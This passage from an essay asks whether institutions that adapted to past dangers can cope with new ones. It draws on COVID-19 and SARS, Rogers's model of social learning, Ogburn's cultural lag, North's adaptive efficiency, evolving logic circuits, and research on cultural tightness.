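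If the model is roughly right, even a society with a large population may forget how to handle a rare emergency. A country of fifty million people may have only a few dozen who know how to run a quarantine, and they get little practice between epidemics.

### SARS and COVID-19

A health ministry has laws, archives and permanent staff, so it ought to remember better than a village. COVID-19 tested this, because some places had recently dealt with related coronaviruses. SARS broke out in 2003, mainly in East Asia. MERS appeared in Saudi Arabia in 2012 and caused a large outbreak in South Korea in 2015.

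These places seem to have learned from earlier outbreaks. China's government took 127 days to complete its initial emergency response to SARS, but 44 days for COVID-19. Saudi Arabia changed its health system because MERS had shown that slow diagnosis and poor sorting of patients in emergency departments could spread infection through a hospital. In a brief for the European Union Institute for Security Studies, Gaub and Boswinkel say that two key factors in a fast response to COVID-19 were awareness of how deadly the virus was and experience of SARS.

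A fast response can still have a bad outcome. China responded much faster to COVID-19 than it had to SARS in 2003, but the virus still spread around the world. Gaub and Boswinkel found that how badly a state suffered depended mostly on the age and health of its population.

Across countries, earlier exposure to SARS or MERS was associated with a significantly lower incidence of COVID-19, even after adjustment for testing policy, national income, population density and several other factors. But the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of more than ten. In the same data, full democracies had a higher incidence than authoritarian states, and this difference was nearly twice as large as the one for SARS and MERS. Democracy itself is unlikely to have caused the difference, and whatever did could also be distorting the SARS and MERS result.

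Many of the places that SARS hit are neighbours, which makes the comparison harder still. Besides a memory of SARS, they share other features, such as closeness to the first outbreak and in some cases strict social norms. Like Thailand and Laos in the case of spicy food, they don't count as independent results. Norway, Finland, Denmark and Iceland also kept case numbers low early on without having been through a serious SARS epidemic, though limited testing may have hidden some infections.

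Experience of SARS probably made governments quicker to act against COVID-19 in 2020. But only 17 years had passed, and many of the officials and doctors who had fought SARS were still working. Bohemian villagers built on higher ground for about 25 years after a flood, so COVID-19 came too soon to test whether governments remember disasters longer than villagers do. A similar virus in 2080 would be a better test.

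### When a threat leaves no survivors

Survivors of the tsunami began the story of the *smong*. If a threat kills everyone whenever it strikes, the living know only that it hasn't struck yet, and they have no evidence about whether their institutions would protect them if it did.

Societies that have never suffered a particular disaster may still believe that their institutions prevented it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 separate worlds, half have careful institutions that keep the risk of extinction down to 1 in 1,000 per year, and half have careless ones that allow a risk of 1 in 100. After a century, about 452 of the careful worlds and 183 of the careless ones survive. Historians in all 635 can truthfully write that their institutions have never failed to prevent extinction. An outsider who could count the worlds would see that careful institutions work better, but the people in each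 world have only their own history, which includes no extinction whether their institutions are careful or careless.

Philosophers disagree about whether such people can learn anything from having survived. Some say they can't, because nobody could have observed the alternative. John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests they can. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, he should suspect that they meant to, even though he could not have observed being dead. By that reasoning, people who began with no idea which kind of world they lived in should now think there is a 71 per cent chance that it is a careful one, since 452 is 71 per cent of 635.

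Even then, more than a quarter of the surviving worlds are careless ones that were lucky. Survival is even weaker evidence of care when the danger is rarer. If both risks were a tenth as large, 495 careful worlds and 452 careless ones would last the century, and the chance of living in a careful one would rise only from 50 to 52 per cent.

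## Whether the world changes faster than the rules

Even if a society has tried a rule hundreds of times and remembers every trial, the record loses its value if the danger has changed since. The American economist Armen Alchian explained in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) why change makes it so hard to learn from results.

### What trial and error needs

Alchian was arguing against the textbook assumption that firms choose whatever earns the most profit. An owner who can't see the future faces a range of possible results from each choice, and the ranges overlap, so no choice is certain to earn the most. To survive, a firm only has to make some profit, and it may manage that by luck. Some economists held that owners still find their way to the best policy by trial and error. Alchian replied that this requires at least two things:

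1. The owner can tell whether a trial succeeded, by comparing its result with what other actions would have brought.
2. The way to the best policy goes uphill at every step, so nobody has to do worse for a while in order to do better later.

He illustrates the second condition with a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of the rock it is on, but to reach the top of the mound it might have to climb down first or hop to another rock, and it can't see far enough to know that. Similarly, a court that improves its procedure one case at a time may end up with the best version of the procedure it started with, although a quite different one would work better after some years of confusion.

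Alchian thought the evidence on whether economic life meets these conditions was "overwhelmingly unfavorable", and in a changing environment the first condition fails completely. For the individual firm, he writes, "Trial and error becomes survival or death." Suppose a baker raises his prices in January and sells less bread in February. If a rival opened across the street in the meantime, he can't tell whether the new prices were a mistake, only whether he can still pay his bills.

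The economy as a whole can still adapt. In another of his examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the people on that road are still driving. If the petrol then moves to a different road, some travellers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route. This works only if there are people on many roads. It does nothing for those left without petrol, so it is a poor model for a danger that everyone has to survive.

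Alchian also warns against inferring too much from long survival. He borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would be playing after a thousand years. Anyone who met a family that had been ahead all that time would suspect skill, although the lead came from chance. Alchian says we can't learn anything about a firm's methods from its having lasted a hundred years until we know how many firms started out with it and what risks they ran. We can learn little more about a constitution from its having lasted that long.

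Uncertainty gives people a good reason to copy whatever has worked for others, and Alchian traces many business customs, such as conventional mark-ups, to this copying. But when conditions change, success often depends on dropping the custom at the right time. People recognise the right time only afterwards, when they call those who broke the custom innovators if they prospered and reckless if they failed.

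### How much change makes copying useless

The anthropologist Alan Rogers put a number on how much change copying can stand. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species called the snerdwump, whose members learn either by testing things themselves or by copying. The standard simplified form of his model works like this:

1. In each generation the environment changes with probability *u*, and the behaviour that used to be correct becomes useless.
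2. Correct behaviour is worth *b*.
3. An individual learner always finds the correct behaviour, but pays a cost *c* to do so.
4. A copier pays nothing and imitates a random member of the previous generation. A share *s* of the population copies.

Let *q* be the chance that a copier's behaviour is correct. For that to happen, the environment must have stayed the same since the last generation, which has probability 1 − *u*, and the person he copied must have been right. That person was either an individual learner, who was certainly right, or another copier, who was right with probability *q*. So:

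*q* = (1 − *u*)[(1 − *s*) + *sq*]

and therefore:

*q* = (1 − *u*)(1 − *s*) / [1 − (1 − *u*)*s*]

If few people copy, the probability *q* that a copier is right is close to the probability that the environment stays the same. If everyone copies, *q* falls to zero because nobody has learned directly from the environment for generations.

An individual learner earns *b* − *c*, and a copier earns *bq* on average. Whichever way of learning pays better becomes more common, so the mixture settles where the two are equal:

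*s* = (*c*/*b* − *u*) / [(1 − *u*)*c*/*b*]

Copying disappears once *u* reaches *c*/*b*. If finding the correct behaviour costs 30 per cent of what it is worth, nobody should copy when the environment has a 30 per cent chance or more of changing in each generation. Below that point, the results are:

| Chance of change per generation | Share of population that copies | Average age of what they copy, in generations |
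|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 42 |
| 5% | 88% | 8 |
| 10% | 74% | 4 |
| 20% | 42% | 1.7 |
| 25% | 22% | 1.3 |
| 30% | 0% | – |

The last column counts the generations since anyone tested the behaviour against the world. In every row where anyone copies, copiers are right exactly 70 per cent of the time. Snerdwumps who follow lore 42 generations old are right no more often than those who copy something their parents' generation has just discovered. In this model, old lore is a sign that the world has been changing slowly, but not that the lore is more reliable.

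Rogers's own version has two possible environments and makes wrong behaviour harmful, but it leads to the same formula when copying is free. He used it to ask when most people could copy while most also behaved correctly. For 90 per cent of people to copy and 95 per cent to behave correctly, the environment would have to change only once in about 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years.

The model's best-known result is that copying eventually leaves the population no better off than if everyone had learned individually. Suppose correct behaviour is worth 100 points, finding it uses up 30, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the environment changes. In a population of individual learners, everyone ends up with 70. The first copier averages 90, because he nearly always copies somebody who is right and doesn't lose the 30 points. Copiers therefore multiply and increasingly copy one another's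 outdated behaviour, until their average also falls to 70.

This result is called Rogers's paradox because it conflicts with the usual view that culture explains the success of the human species. *Model 18*, a chapter of Alex Mesoudi's online textbook, compares copiers to birds that follow other birds to food. The followers eat well but find no food themselves, so the flock gains nothing from having them.

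Rogers took the benefits of human culture to be obvious and concluded that something outside his model must produce them. The snerdwumps in the model don't favour successful individuals when they copy, don't improve what they have copied, and don't choose when to copy and when to investigate.

Assuming that individual learners always find the right answer favours replacing tradition with fresh thinking. *Model 18* relaxes this assumption by giving them a probability *p* of success. Copying then disappears only when *u* reaches *c*/(*bp*). If learners are right half the time and *c* is the same as before, the threshold rises from 30 to 60 per cent. The worse people are at working out an answer, the faster the world must change before they should give up what they inherited, which fits Hayek's complaint about planners.

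High stakes, by contrast, favour searching for the right behaviour over copying others. If the benefit of the right behaviour is a hundred times the effort of finding it, and people who look for it do find it, copying stops being worthwhile once the environment changes more often than once in a hundred generations. A government facing a danger that could do great harm should therefore be more willing to fund new research, provided the research has a fair chance of succeeding.

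None of these thresholds applies directly to a parliament. Rogers says his model is probably "a poor guide" to social behaviour, where success depends on what other people do. Nobody has calculated how fast the world must change before an old constitution stops being worth keeping.

### Copying selectively

Real people can both copy and experiment. *Model 18* simulates critical social learning, a strategy that Magnus Enquist and his colleagues proposed in 2007. A critical learner copies first, checks whether the behaviour works, and experiments only if it doesn't. In the simulation, such learners almost take over the population. They copy with little effort while the environment is stable and experiment when it changes. Their average payoff never falls below that of individual learners, so this kind of copying does make the population better off.

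Critical learning depends on being able to check whether a copied practice works. A fisherman can see that a net is catching nothing and make another. But in a dry year a villager can't see whether the dyke is high enough for the next great flood. He has no result to judge it by, so he copies what others have done. Critical learning therefore protects people best against dangers that give frequent, survivable warnings.

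A computer tournament produced a more surprising case for copying. Rendell and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, offered €10,000 for the best strategy for learning in a changing world and received 104 entries. The simulated world had 100 possible behaviours, each with its own payoff, which could change at any time. In each round of the game an agent could do one of the following:

- Innovate, which revealed the true payoff of a behaviour it didn't know.
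- Observe, which showed what another agent was doing, with some risk of error.
- Exploit, which meant performing a behaviour it already knew and collecting the payoff.

Copying took one round, as innovating did, and in the first stage 53 per cent of attempts to copy added nothing new, mostly because the agent already knew the behaviour. Even so, the winning strategy, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by copying. When Rendell and colleagues altered it so that it could only innovate, it came last among the finalists. In contests between the two versions, the innovating one began to establish itself only when payoffs had at least a 50 per cent chance of changing each round.

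Copying did well because agents mostly performed the best behaviour they knew. An innovator got a behaviour at random, but a copier got one that another agent had already chosen from several. When Rendell and colleagues removed this filter, copying did badly. A snerdwump has no such filter, because it knows only one behaviour and passes it on whether or not it works.

But the tournament also produced a new form of Rogers's paradox. Winning strategies tended to do poorly when everyone in a population used them, because they relied on others' discoveries. Populations that used some of the lower-ranked strategies did better. Strategies that relied heavily on copying could also invade populations that mixed copying with innovation, which might leave everyone worse off.

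The simulated world was also forgiving. Every agent had the same 1-in-50 chance of dying in each round, whatever it did, so a bad choice reduced its income and offspring but never killed it. Payoffs changed one behaviour at a time, so a change seldom made everything an agent knew useless. Agents also saw their payoffs immediately. If the world contained a rare danger, the filter that made copying so successful would remove precautions that lower everyday payoffs, just as villagers who copy their richest neighbours give up their dykes.

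The tournament's top two strategies shared a formula for deciding how far to trust old information:

expected payoff = *w*(1 − *p*)^*i* + *m*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*i*]

Here *w* is the payoff the agent last saw, *i* is the number of rounds since then, *p* is the estimated chance of change per round, and *m* is the average payoff of all behaviours. As information ages, the agent relies less on what it saw and more on the average. What it saw loses half its weight after about 69 rounds if payoffs change in 1 per cent of rounds, and after about seven if they change in 10 per cent.

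The count starts from the last observation, however old the behaviour is. Suppose villagers adopted a rule for floods 500 years ago and last needed it 200 years ago, and the river has a 1 per cent chance each year of changing enough to matter. By this formula, the evidence from the last flood keeps only 13 per cent of its weight. A historian who credits the rule with all 500 years wrongly includes the last 200, when nobody learned whether it still works.

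### Why a variable climate may have favoured culture

The size of a change matters as well as its frequency. *A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* describes simulations that varied both. In the most stable environments, learning disappeared. In the least stable, where changes were frequent and large, most populations evolved to rely on individual learning alone. When changes were equally frequent but small, nearly all populations evolved a mixture of copying and individual learning. A society whose storms get slightly worse every decade can probably keep its traditional way of building with some adjustments, but a sudden change in a river's course might make a whole set of customs useless.

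This helps explain a view that at first seems to contradict Rogers. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, interviewed in Joseph Noel Walker's *How Ice Age Climate Chaos Made Humans Cultural Animals*, have long argued that an unstable climate favoured culture in the first place. During the ice ages, conditions often changed too quickly for genes to keep up, but slowly enough for the older generation's knowledge to be worth copying. According to *Social learning and memory*, one of the field's most consistent findings is that copying is most useful in a fairly stable environment, though this too depends on assumptions about how people's stock of knowledge works.

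If Boyd and Richerson are right, a variable climate favored the ability to learn from others, but any particular thing people learned could still be lost. In the interview, Boyd suggests that early toolmaking may have arisen in "little bubbles" that lasted for a time and then disappeared, and Richerson adds that some tools may have been useful only in certain habitats. On their account, the unstable climate also ruled out farming, and with it the traditions that villages and later states depend on.

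### Ancestral climate and attachment to tradition

In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, the economists Giuliano and Nunn (2021) tested whether people value tradition more today if their ancestors lived in a stable environment. They expected this because, in a version of Rogers's model with the same threshold, a stable environment makes copying worthwhile.

To measure stability, they used reconstructions of past temperatures, based on evidence such as tree rings, ice cores and coral. They divided the years from 500 to 1900 into seventy generations of 20 years, worked out the average conditions in each, and calculated how much these averages varied. A place with wild weather from year to year but similar averages in each generation counts as stable. They then linked the results to the places where ethnic groups traditionally lived, and compared people in four ways:

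1. How much people in different countries, and in different ethnic groups within a country, say they value tradition.
2. How far countries have kept old patterns of women's work, polygamy and marriage between cousins.
3. Whether the descendants of immigrants to the United States marry within their ancestral group and speak its language at home.
4. Whether Indigenous people in the United States and Canada still speak their traditional languages.

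In all four comparisons, people whose ancestors had experienced a less stable climate were less attached to tradition. The immigrants' descendants who were compared now live in the same country, so differences in today's climate can't explain the result among them.

The paper became influential, and other economists then checked its code. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, concluded that the relationship is "more nuanced" than Giuliano and Nunn had reported. The 2024 version of their replication lists 26 coding mistakes, meaning places where the code or data didn't match the published description. After they fixed the 14 they could with the material available, 9 of the 17 main estimates they rechecked became indistinguishable from zero.

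In 2024, Giuliano and Nunn published a corrigendum that changed "mother tongue" to "language spoken at home" for one survey, described more precisely which English-speaking groups they had left out, and explained that they treated places outside metropolitan areas as a separate category. They also replied separately to an earlier draft of the replication in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2024), maintaining that their original results were correct and that most of the supposed mistakes were reasonable choices about whom to include.

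Much of the dispute about immigrants' descendants concerns seven places of origin where English is an official language, including Canada, India and the Philippines. They account for only about 4 to 6 per cent of the sample. Bertoli and colleagues dropped them because the original paper said it had excluded such countries. Giuliano and Nunn answer that French Canadians and Filipinos traditionally speak other languages, so there is "no logical reason" to leave them out. That is a good reason to keep them, but the measure of distance from the language of the United States used English as French Canadians' ancestral language, so keeping them also requires correcting that figure.

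The other large dispute is about people outside metropolitan areas, who make up 60 to 75 per cent of the sample of Indigenous Americans. The original code put them all in one category, although the article described its comparisons as between people in the same location. Bertoli and colleagues report results with and without them. Giuliano and Nunn object that dropping them removes most of the people the test is about. I expect an analyst would prefer their alternative, which is to separate rural areas by state.

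When they separated rural areas in this way, their results held.

With the feasible corrections in place, the results look like this:

| What the test measures | Link with a less stable ancestral climate, after corrections |
|---|---|
| Marriage within the ancestral group | Barely changed; clear for women grouped by their mother's country of birth, weak or absent in the other three comparisons |
| Ancestral language at home, all descendants of immigrants | Disappears |
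| The same, for those living with their parents | Smaller |
| Passing the language from parent to child, immigrant families | Stronger than before |
| Indigenous language at home, United States | Survives with rural people included; mostly disappears without them |
| Stated importance of tradition; old customs across countries | Not recalculated |

Bertoli and colleagues describe the result for people living with their parents as insignificant, although their table marks it as significant at the 5 per cent level. The published abstract also softens their summary. It omits the phrase "almost invariably a smaller and non-significant coefficient", which appeared in the working paper *Understanding cultural persistence and change* (2024).

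The surviving effects are modest. In the clearest marriage result, a one-standard-deviation difference in ancestral climate goes with a drop of about 4 percentage points in a woman's chance of marrying within her group, which averages 32 per cent. After the corrections, the Indigenous results rest on only 19 peoples. There is some evidence that a stable past makes people hold on to tradition, but it is weaker than the original article suggested.

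Even the original results measure only how much people trust tradition, not whether the tradition deserves it. If Giuliano and Nunn are right, some of that trust comes from how stable the climate was centuries ago. A people whose ancestors lived in a stable climate could therefore go on trusting its customs even while the dangers around it were changing faster than ever.

### Laws that arrive late

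Before a legislature can replace an outdated rule, it has to notice the problem, agree on its cause and outvote those who like things as they are. The American sociologist William Ogburn named this kind of delay cultural lag in his book *Social Change* (1922). He distinguished material culture, such as tools, factories and houses, from the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to it. He thought material culture usually changes first, and people suffer from the poor fit until the rest catches up. Americans, for example, went on felling trees as if forests were unlimited long after forests had become scarce.

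His best-known case is industrial accidents. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue his employer and prove negligence. He could lose if his own carelessness had contributed to the accident, if a fellow worker had caused it, or if the court held that he had accepted the risk by taking the job. These rules were tolerable in a small workshop, where a man used hand tools and knew everyone around him. They worked badly for railways and steel mills, where a worker could lose an arm because of a mistake by someone he had never met, or in an accident that was no identifiable person's fault.

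Ogburn estimated that machinery had made the old law unsuitable by about 1870, but American states did not begin to replace it until around 1910, about forty years later. The new laws paid injured workers a fixed compensation regardless of who was to blame.

Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884, and Britain passed a compensation act in 1897, so American legislators had working examples to copy. New York passed a compulsory law in 1910, but the state's highest court struck it down on 24 March 1911. The next day, a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in Manhattan killed 146 people. Wisconsin passed a lasting compensation law that year, and New York amended its constitution in 1913 to allow a compulsory one. By 1920, 42 of the 48 states had compensation laws, and Mississippi became the last to pass one in 1948.

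This was a favourable case for learning. Accidents happened every day, most of the people who saw them survived, and nobody doubted that machines were injuring workers. If learning still took forty years, there is little reason to expect existing institutions to adjust quickly to a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

A delay in updating the law matters more when conditions soon change again. If legislators always take 40 years to respond to a change, and conditions change every 200 years, the law is out of date for a fifth of the time. If conditions change every 50 years, it is out of date for four-fifths of the time. If they change every 30 years, legislators pass each new law after the conditions it was meant for have gone. AI is changing much faster than that.

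Sociologists have criticised Ogburn's idea since the 1930s. Robert MacIver objected that one thing can lag behind another only if both are moving along the same scale. Steam engines and negligence law have no common measure of progress. Saying that the law was forty years late requires a view of what it should have been in 1870, and employers and workers would have disagreed about that.

Ogburn later tried to make the claim easier to test. In a 1957 essay, he said that anyone who alleges a lag must identify two things that depend on each other, show that they once fitted well, show with dates that one changed before or more than the other, and show that they now fit less well.

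Hayek's own example does not clearly meet the second requirement. In 1837 an English court introduced the rule that a worker could not recover damages for a fellow worker's mistake, and a Massachusetts court adopted it in 1842 in the case of a railway engineer who had lost his hand. Industry was already growing by then, so the rule was not left over from the small workshop, and it favoured employers from the start. Class interest, which Hayek suspected was the usual cause of bad law, explains the rule at least as well as the law's slowness to change does.

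The two explanations call for different remedies. If legislators are slow because they don't understand a new machine, better information should help. It may not help if the people who profit from the old rule are blocking a new one, because they may already understand the machine. Reform became easier in the United States partly because many large employers had begun to fear lawsuits and prefer fixed payments. Ogburn counted differences between social groups among the causes of delay, but the word "lag" makes it sound as though the law would have caught up by itself.

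The word also suggests that technology leads and law ought to follow, although legislators could have required guards on dangerous machines and so changed the factory to suit the worker. Ogburn accepted in his later essay that ideas or laws may change before technology, though in most of his examples technology changes first. He also chose cases with long delays and did not count the laws that changed in time, so his forty years shows that adjustment can be slow but may not be typical.

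## Whether adaptation to old threats helps against new ones

American accident law failed when industrial machinery arrived. The press and the state legislatures helped replace it, though both were older than the steel mills and neither was designed to deal with industrial machines. A defender of tradition can therefore admit that many old rules are out of date, because he mainly trusts the means of replacing them.

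The best reply to the argument from missing trials is that many existing institutions can deal with new problems. Courts can hear disputes about machines that didn't exist when the courts were founded. Scientists can investigate a disease that no doctor has seen before. Insurers can spread the cost of a loss they didn't foresee, and a free press can publish a warning that officials would rather ignore. Competing firms can try several solutions at once. Under a constitution that divides power, one branch of government can stop another's mistake. Hayek compared rules to a knife or a hammer, which are useful in many different situations, and these institutions fit the comparison better than most rules do.

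### Surprise as something that recurs

Selection may even have favoured such institutions because they cope with surprises. Each plague, invasion or invention was new to the people who first met it, but surprises of some kind occurred in every century.

Suppose half the villages in a region have granaries. They lose 10 per cent of their people in a drought, but 50 per cent in any other disaster. The other half have no granaries but a good council, and they lose 30 per cent in any disaster. A drought comes, followed by a raid, a cattle plague and a flood. The villages with granaries keep about 11 per cent of their people, and the villages with councils keep about 24 per cent. The general-purpose institution did better even though no disaster happened twice.

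On this view, a parliament's trials can be surprises of any kind, including both floods and wars, and an old parliament has had a great many. But the example assumes that councils lose 30 per cent in every disaster, including the next one, and nobody knows whether that is true of a threat without precedent. Counting all surprises together also has the same problem as Bostrom's list of familiar risks, where the choice of heading determined how much experience humanity seemed to have.

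### North on a changing world

The economist Douglass North developed a version of this reply. *Understanding the Process of Economic Change* (North 2005) calls a society adaptively efficient if it keeps changing or creating institutions as new problems arise. People must be free to try different solutions, and the society must have a way to eliminate those that fail. North credits Hayek with this idea and thinks it explains much of the material success of the United States. His contrasting example is the Soviet Union, whose leaders could see that agriculture was failing but looked for remedies only within Marxist orthodoxy.

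North doesn't think adaptive efficiency works against everything. He distinguishes an ergodic world, in which averages from past observations remain a good guide to the future, from a non-ergodic one, in which they don't. In the fifteenth century, for example, marine insurers collected information on ships, cargoes, routes and wrecks, and so turned an unknown danger into a risk they could price. Their figures stayed useful as long as ships and seas stayed much the same, but nobody could have used them to predict what submarines would do to shipping.

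In North's view, people live in a non-ergodic world largely of their own making. They have greatly reduced the dangers of nature, but the technology and institutions they used to do so have created new uncertainties.

North thinks a society's chances depend on how new the problem is and on what its culture has prepared it for. For example, some economies had traditions that helped them build institutions for trading with strangers, and they managed the change from dealing only with people they knew, while economies without such traditions failed. He writes that success is "just luck" when something is truly novel, and that a society fails when a new experience is so remote from its beliefs and institutions that it lacks the "building blocks" for a solution.

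North's theory supports relying on old institutions for problems that resemble earlier ones in some important way, but he offers no way to measure the resemblance. He is also cautious about the American example, which he attributes partly to informal habits that restrain monopoly. These arose through "more good fortune than intent", and nobody knows how to reproduce them quickly. Most Latin American countries adopted constitutions modelled on that of the United States after independence, with very different results. If institutions depend heavily on unwritten habits, a country could lose those habits while its courts and elections still looked the same from outside. North notes that every past society eventually decayed, and sees no guarantee that this one won't.

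A further difficulty, which North does not dwell on, is that a society that learns by trial and error has to survive its errors. Adaptive efficiency is therefore a very good reason to expect a country to cope with a new kind of bank or engine, but a much weaker reason to expect it to cope with a danger that could destroy it the first time it occurs.

### Circuits that evolved to meet new goals

A computer simulation gives a more exact account of when a varied past prepares a population for something new. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) asked in *Facilitated Variation* how random mutations can so often produce useful novelties. In Darwin's finches, for instance, changing the amount of a single growth signal can reshape the whole beak. The simulation evolved small logic circuits and RNA molecules, which fold into shapes.

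The circuits evolved as follows:

1. Each circuit has four inputs, *x*, *y*, *w* and *z*, which can be on or off, and up to twelve simple gates. A string of 104 bits fixes the wiring.
2. A circuit's score is the share of the 16 possible input combinations for which it gives the right output.
3. In each generation, high-scoring circuits leave more copies in a population of 5,000, and copying introduces random mutations.
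4. The process runs for 100,000 generations.

Some populations of circuits always had the same goal, such as to switch on if *x* and *y* differ or if *w* and *z* differ. For other populations, one part of the goal changed every 20 generations. After the first change, a circuit might have to switch on if *x* and *y* match or if *w* and *z* differ. The changing goals always consisted of the same few parts.

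Within a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals often needed only one generation and one or two mutations to adapt to a goal they had faced before. Populations that had always had the same goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations to adapt when it changed.

Parter and colleagues then set goals that neither population had seen. They mixed the two populations half and half and watched whose descendants took over:

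| New goal for the circuits | Contests won by the population with a varied past |
|---|---|
| Familiar parts in a new combination | About 75% |
| One new part, the rest familiar | About 70% |
| A goal chosen at random | About 50% |

A varied past therefore helped a good deal when the new goal shared parts with old ones, but otherwise didn't help. The RNA results were weaker. Molecules that had evolved towards several related shapes won about 68 per cent of contests when the new shape combined familiar parts, but had no significant advantage when one part was new.

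The circuits with a varied past did well because of the structure they had evolved. They had a separate module for each part of the goal, and a mutation at one of a few key positions could turn a module that detected a difference into one that detected a match, without disturbing the rest. A random mutation was therefore unusually likely to produce something useful, as long as the next goal had the same form. *How evolution learns to generalise* relates this ability to adapt to new goals to generalisation in learning systems, which is the ability to handle cases they haven't seen.

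Variety alone didn't make the populations adaptable. When goals alternated at random, with no parts in common, the populations typically found no solution that could adapt quickly to both. In some cases they could learn to switch between two particular goals, but they still did poorly on a new one.

The adaptable circuits also usually contained more gates than their current goal required. When Parter and colleagues held the goal constant and slightly penalised extra gates, the circuits lost most of their adaptability within a few tens of generations. A government could similarly lose its ability to adapt during a long quiet period if each year's budget removes staff and powers that seem unnecessary.

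### From circuits to institutions

The simulations suggest a condition. Success against many past shocks is evidence about a new threat only if the threat shares structure with those shocks, meaning that the institution can deal with it by doing mostly what it has done before. For the institutions in the defender's list, the main requirements are fairly clear:

| Institution | What it needs from a new threat |
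|---|---|
| Courts | Victims who can sue, and a culprit whom a court can identify and reach |
| Science | Something to observe or test before the worst harm is done |
| Insurance | Losses that hit some people while others can still pay |
| Free press | Signs that reporters can find and readers can understand in time |
| Competition | Failures that stay small |
| Divided power | Time for one body to stop another's mistake |

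A threat can be new in almost every other way and still meet these requirements. The first aeroplane crashes were unlike earlier accidents, but they left wreckage to examine, relatives who could sue, and plenty of unharmed people who could learn from them. An all-out nuclear war would meet hardly any of the requirements, even though humanity has been through thousands of wars, so experience of earlier wars is a weaker guide to it than one might expect.

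A biological model can support this condition but can't show how adaptable any real institution is. The circuits took a few thousand generations to become adaptable, or 100 or more changes of goal, in a population of 5,000. No family of parliaments has had that many rivals or that much selection. The researchers also chose the parts that made up each goal and kept those parts the same. Nobody does this for a legislature, which has to work out whether a new danger contains anything familiar.

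North points out that institutions have an advantage because people change them on purpose. A legislature can rewrite a law because somebody has described a danger convincingly, whereas a circuit needs a mutation to change. But the beliefs that guide these changes may be wrong, and North thinks that through most of history they were.

The simulations also allow for more optimism than Alchian's example of the travellers. In his example, the economy adapted only because different people had happened to take different roads. The circuits with a varied past had less genetic variety than the others, but they adapted quickly because each circuit was easy to modify. Similarly, a single country could be adaptable without having many rivals.

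Even so, the adaptable circuits did badly when the goal first changed. A circuit that correctly detects whether *x* and *y* differ or *w* and *z* differ gives the right output for only 8 of the 16 combinations when the new goal is to detect whether *x* and *y* match or *w* and *z* differ. A broken circuit that is always on would get 12 right. The population recovered quickly because some circuits soon had a useful mutation and left more copies. It was good at recovering from failure rather than succeeding the first time, and it could recover only because there were still circuits to copy after the failure.

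### Strict and permissive cultures in the pandemic

COVID-19 offers a rough test of whether people's adaptations to old threats help against new ones. Psychologists call a culture tight if it has strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and loose if it is more permissive. *Where You Are Is Who You Are?* reports that, across 33 nations, those that had historically faced more ecological and other threats had tighter cultures. A plausible explanation is that people who often faced famine, invasion or disease had to act together, and strict norms helped them do it. If so, habits formed under old threats might also help against a new virus.

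Michele Gelfand, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, and her colleagues tested this in 57 countries, using cases and deaths up to October 2020. They adjusted for wealth, inequality, population density, likely under-reporting and several other factors. Their estimates for very loose and very tight countries differed enormously:

| Per million people | Loose countries | Tight countries |
|---|---|---|
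| Cases | 7,132 | 1,428 |
| Deaths | 183 | 21 |

Gelfand and her colleagues also built a model in which tight groups began cooperating much sooner under threat and survived more often. About 70 per cent of people in tight countries feared catching the virus, compared with 49 per cent in loose ones.

Callaghan (2026), in *Cultural tightness and scientific capacity*, examined 40 countries over the period before vaccines and again found fewer cases and deaths in tighter ones. However, when he replaced Gelfand's measure with one based on how much people within a country differ in their survey answers, the association was in the same direction but not statistically significant in the main models. If tightness is as important as the original estimates suggest, two reasonable measures of nearly the same thing should agree more closely.

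Other cultural traits may explain the pattern instead. Michael Muthukrishna reanalysed Gelfand's data to explain how cases developed over time. Collectivism, or putting the group before the individual, accounted for 36 per cent of the differences by itself, while tightness accounted for 4 per cent and government efficiency for 7 per cent. But Callaghan's results don't clearly support collectivism as the explanation. He found no clear association with loyalty to family and organisations, and in his models more individualist countries had somewhat fewer cases.

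Results like these can easily change with the choice of measure because there are only a few dozen countries. As with spicy food, neighbouring countries also aren't independent data points. Some of the tight countries had been through SARS, and that experience could produce much of the same pattern.

There were also clear exceptions. ScienceAlert notes that New Zealand is loose and did well, while India and Botswana are tight and did less well. In an interview with WGCU News (2021), Gelfand describes New Zealand as a loose culture that tightened under threat. That explanation is reasonable for one country, but it changes the claim. The useful trait would then be the ability to tighten when necessary, which a country's usual tightness doesn't measure.

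The link between tightness and old threats is uncertain too. A reanalysis of the survey data behind that link separated how tight people perceive their society to be from how strict its norms are, and found almost no correlation between the two (0.05). Only strictness was associated with high child mortality in the past. The scale in the COVID-19 study seems to measure perceived tightness, so even if perceived tightness protected people, it may not have been an adaptation to earlier dangers.

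The result was different for climate change. In *Cultural tightness does not predict action on the collective threat of climate change*, Drummond, Hall and colleagues (2021) compared Gelfand's tightness scores with countries' carbon dioxide emissions per person. They found almost no correlation (0.008), and adjusting for income and other factors made no difference. Emissions depend heavily on a country's industry and fuels, so they are a crude measure of how hard people are trying to reduce them. But Drummond and colleagues suggest good reasons why strict norms might not help against this threat. People feel that they can do little about the climate, they expect the harm to come later, and political groups have already taken sides, so people may follow the norms of their own group instead of society's.

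The first two obstacles did not apply to COVID-19. Although the virus was new, people were already familiar with contagion, and they could see which neighbours were keeping away from others and which were falling ill. In the simulation's terms, the threat was mostly a new combination of familiar parts, so one would expect old habits to help. The evidence suggests that they did, though nobody has measured well how much.

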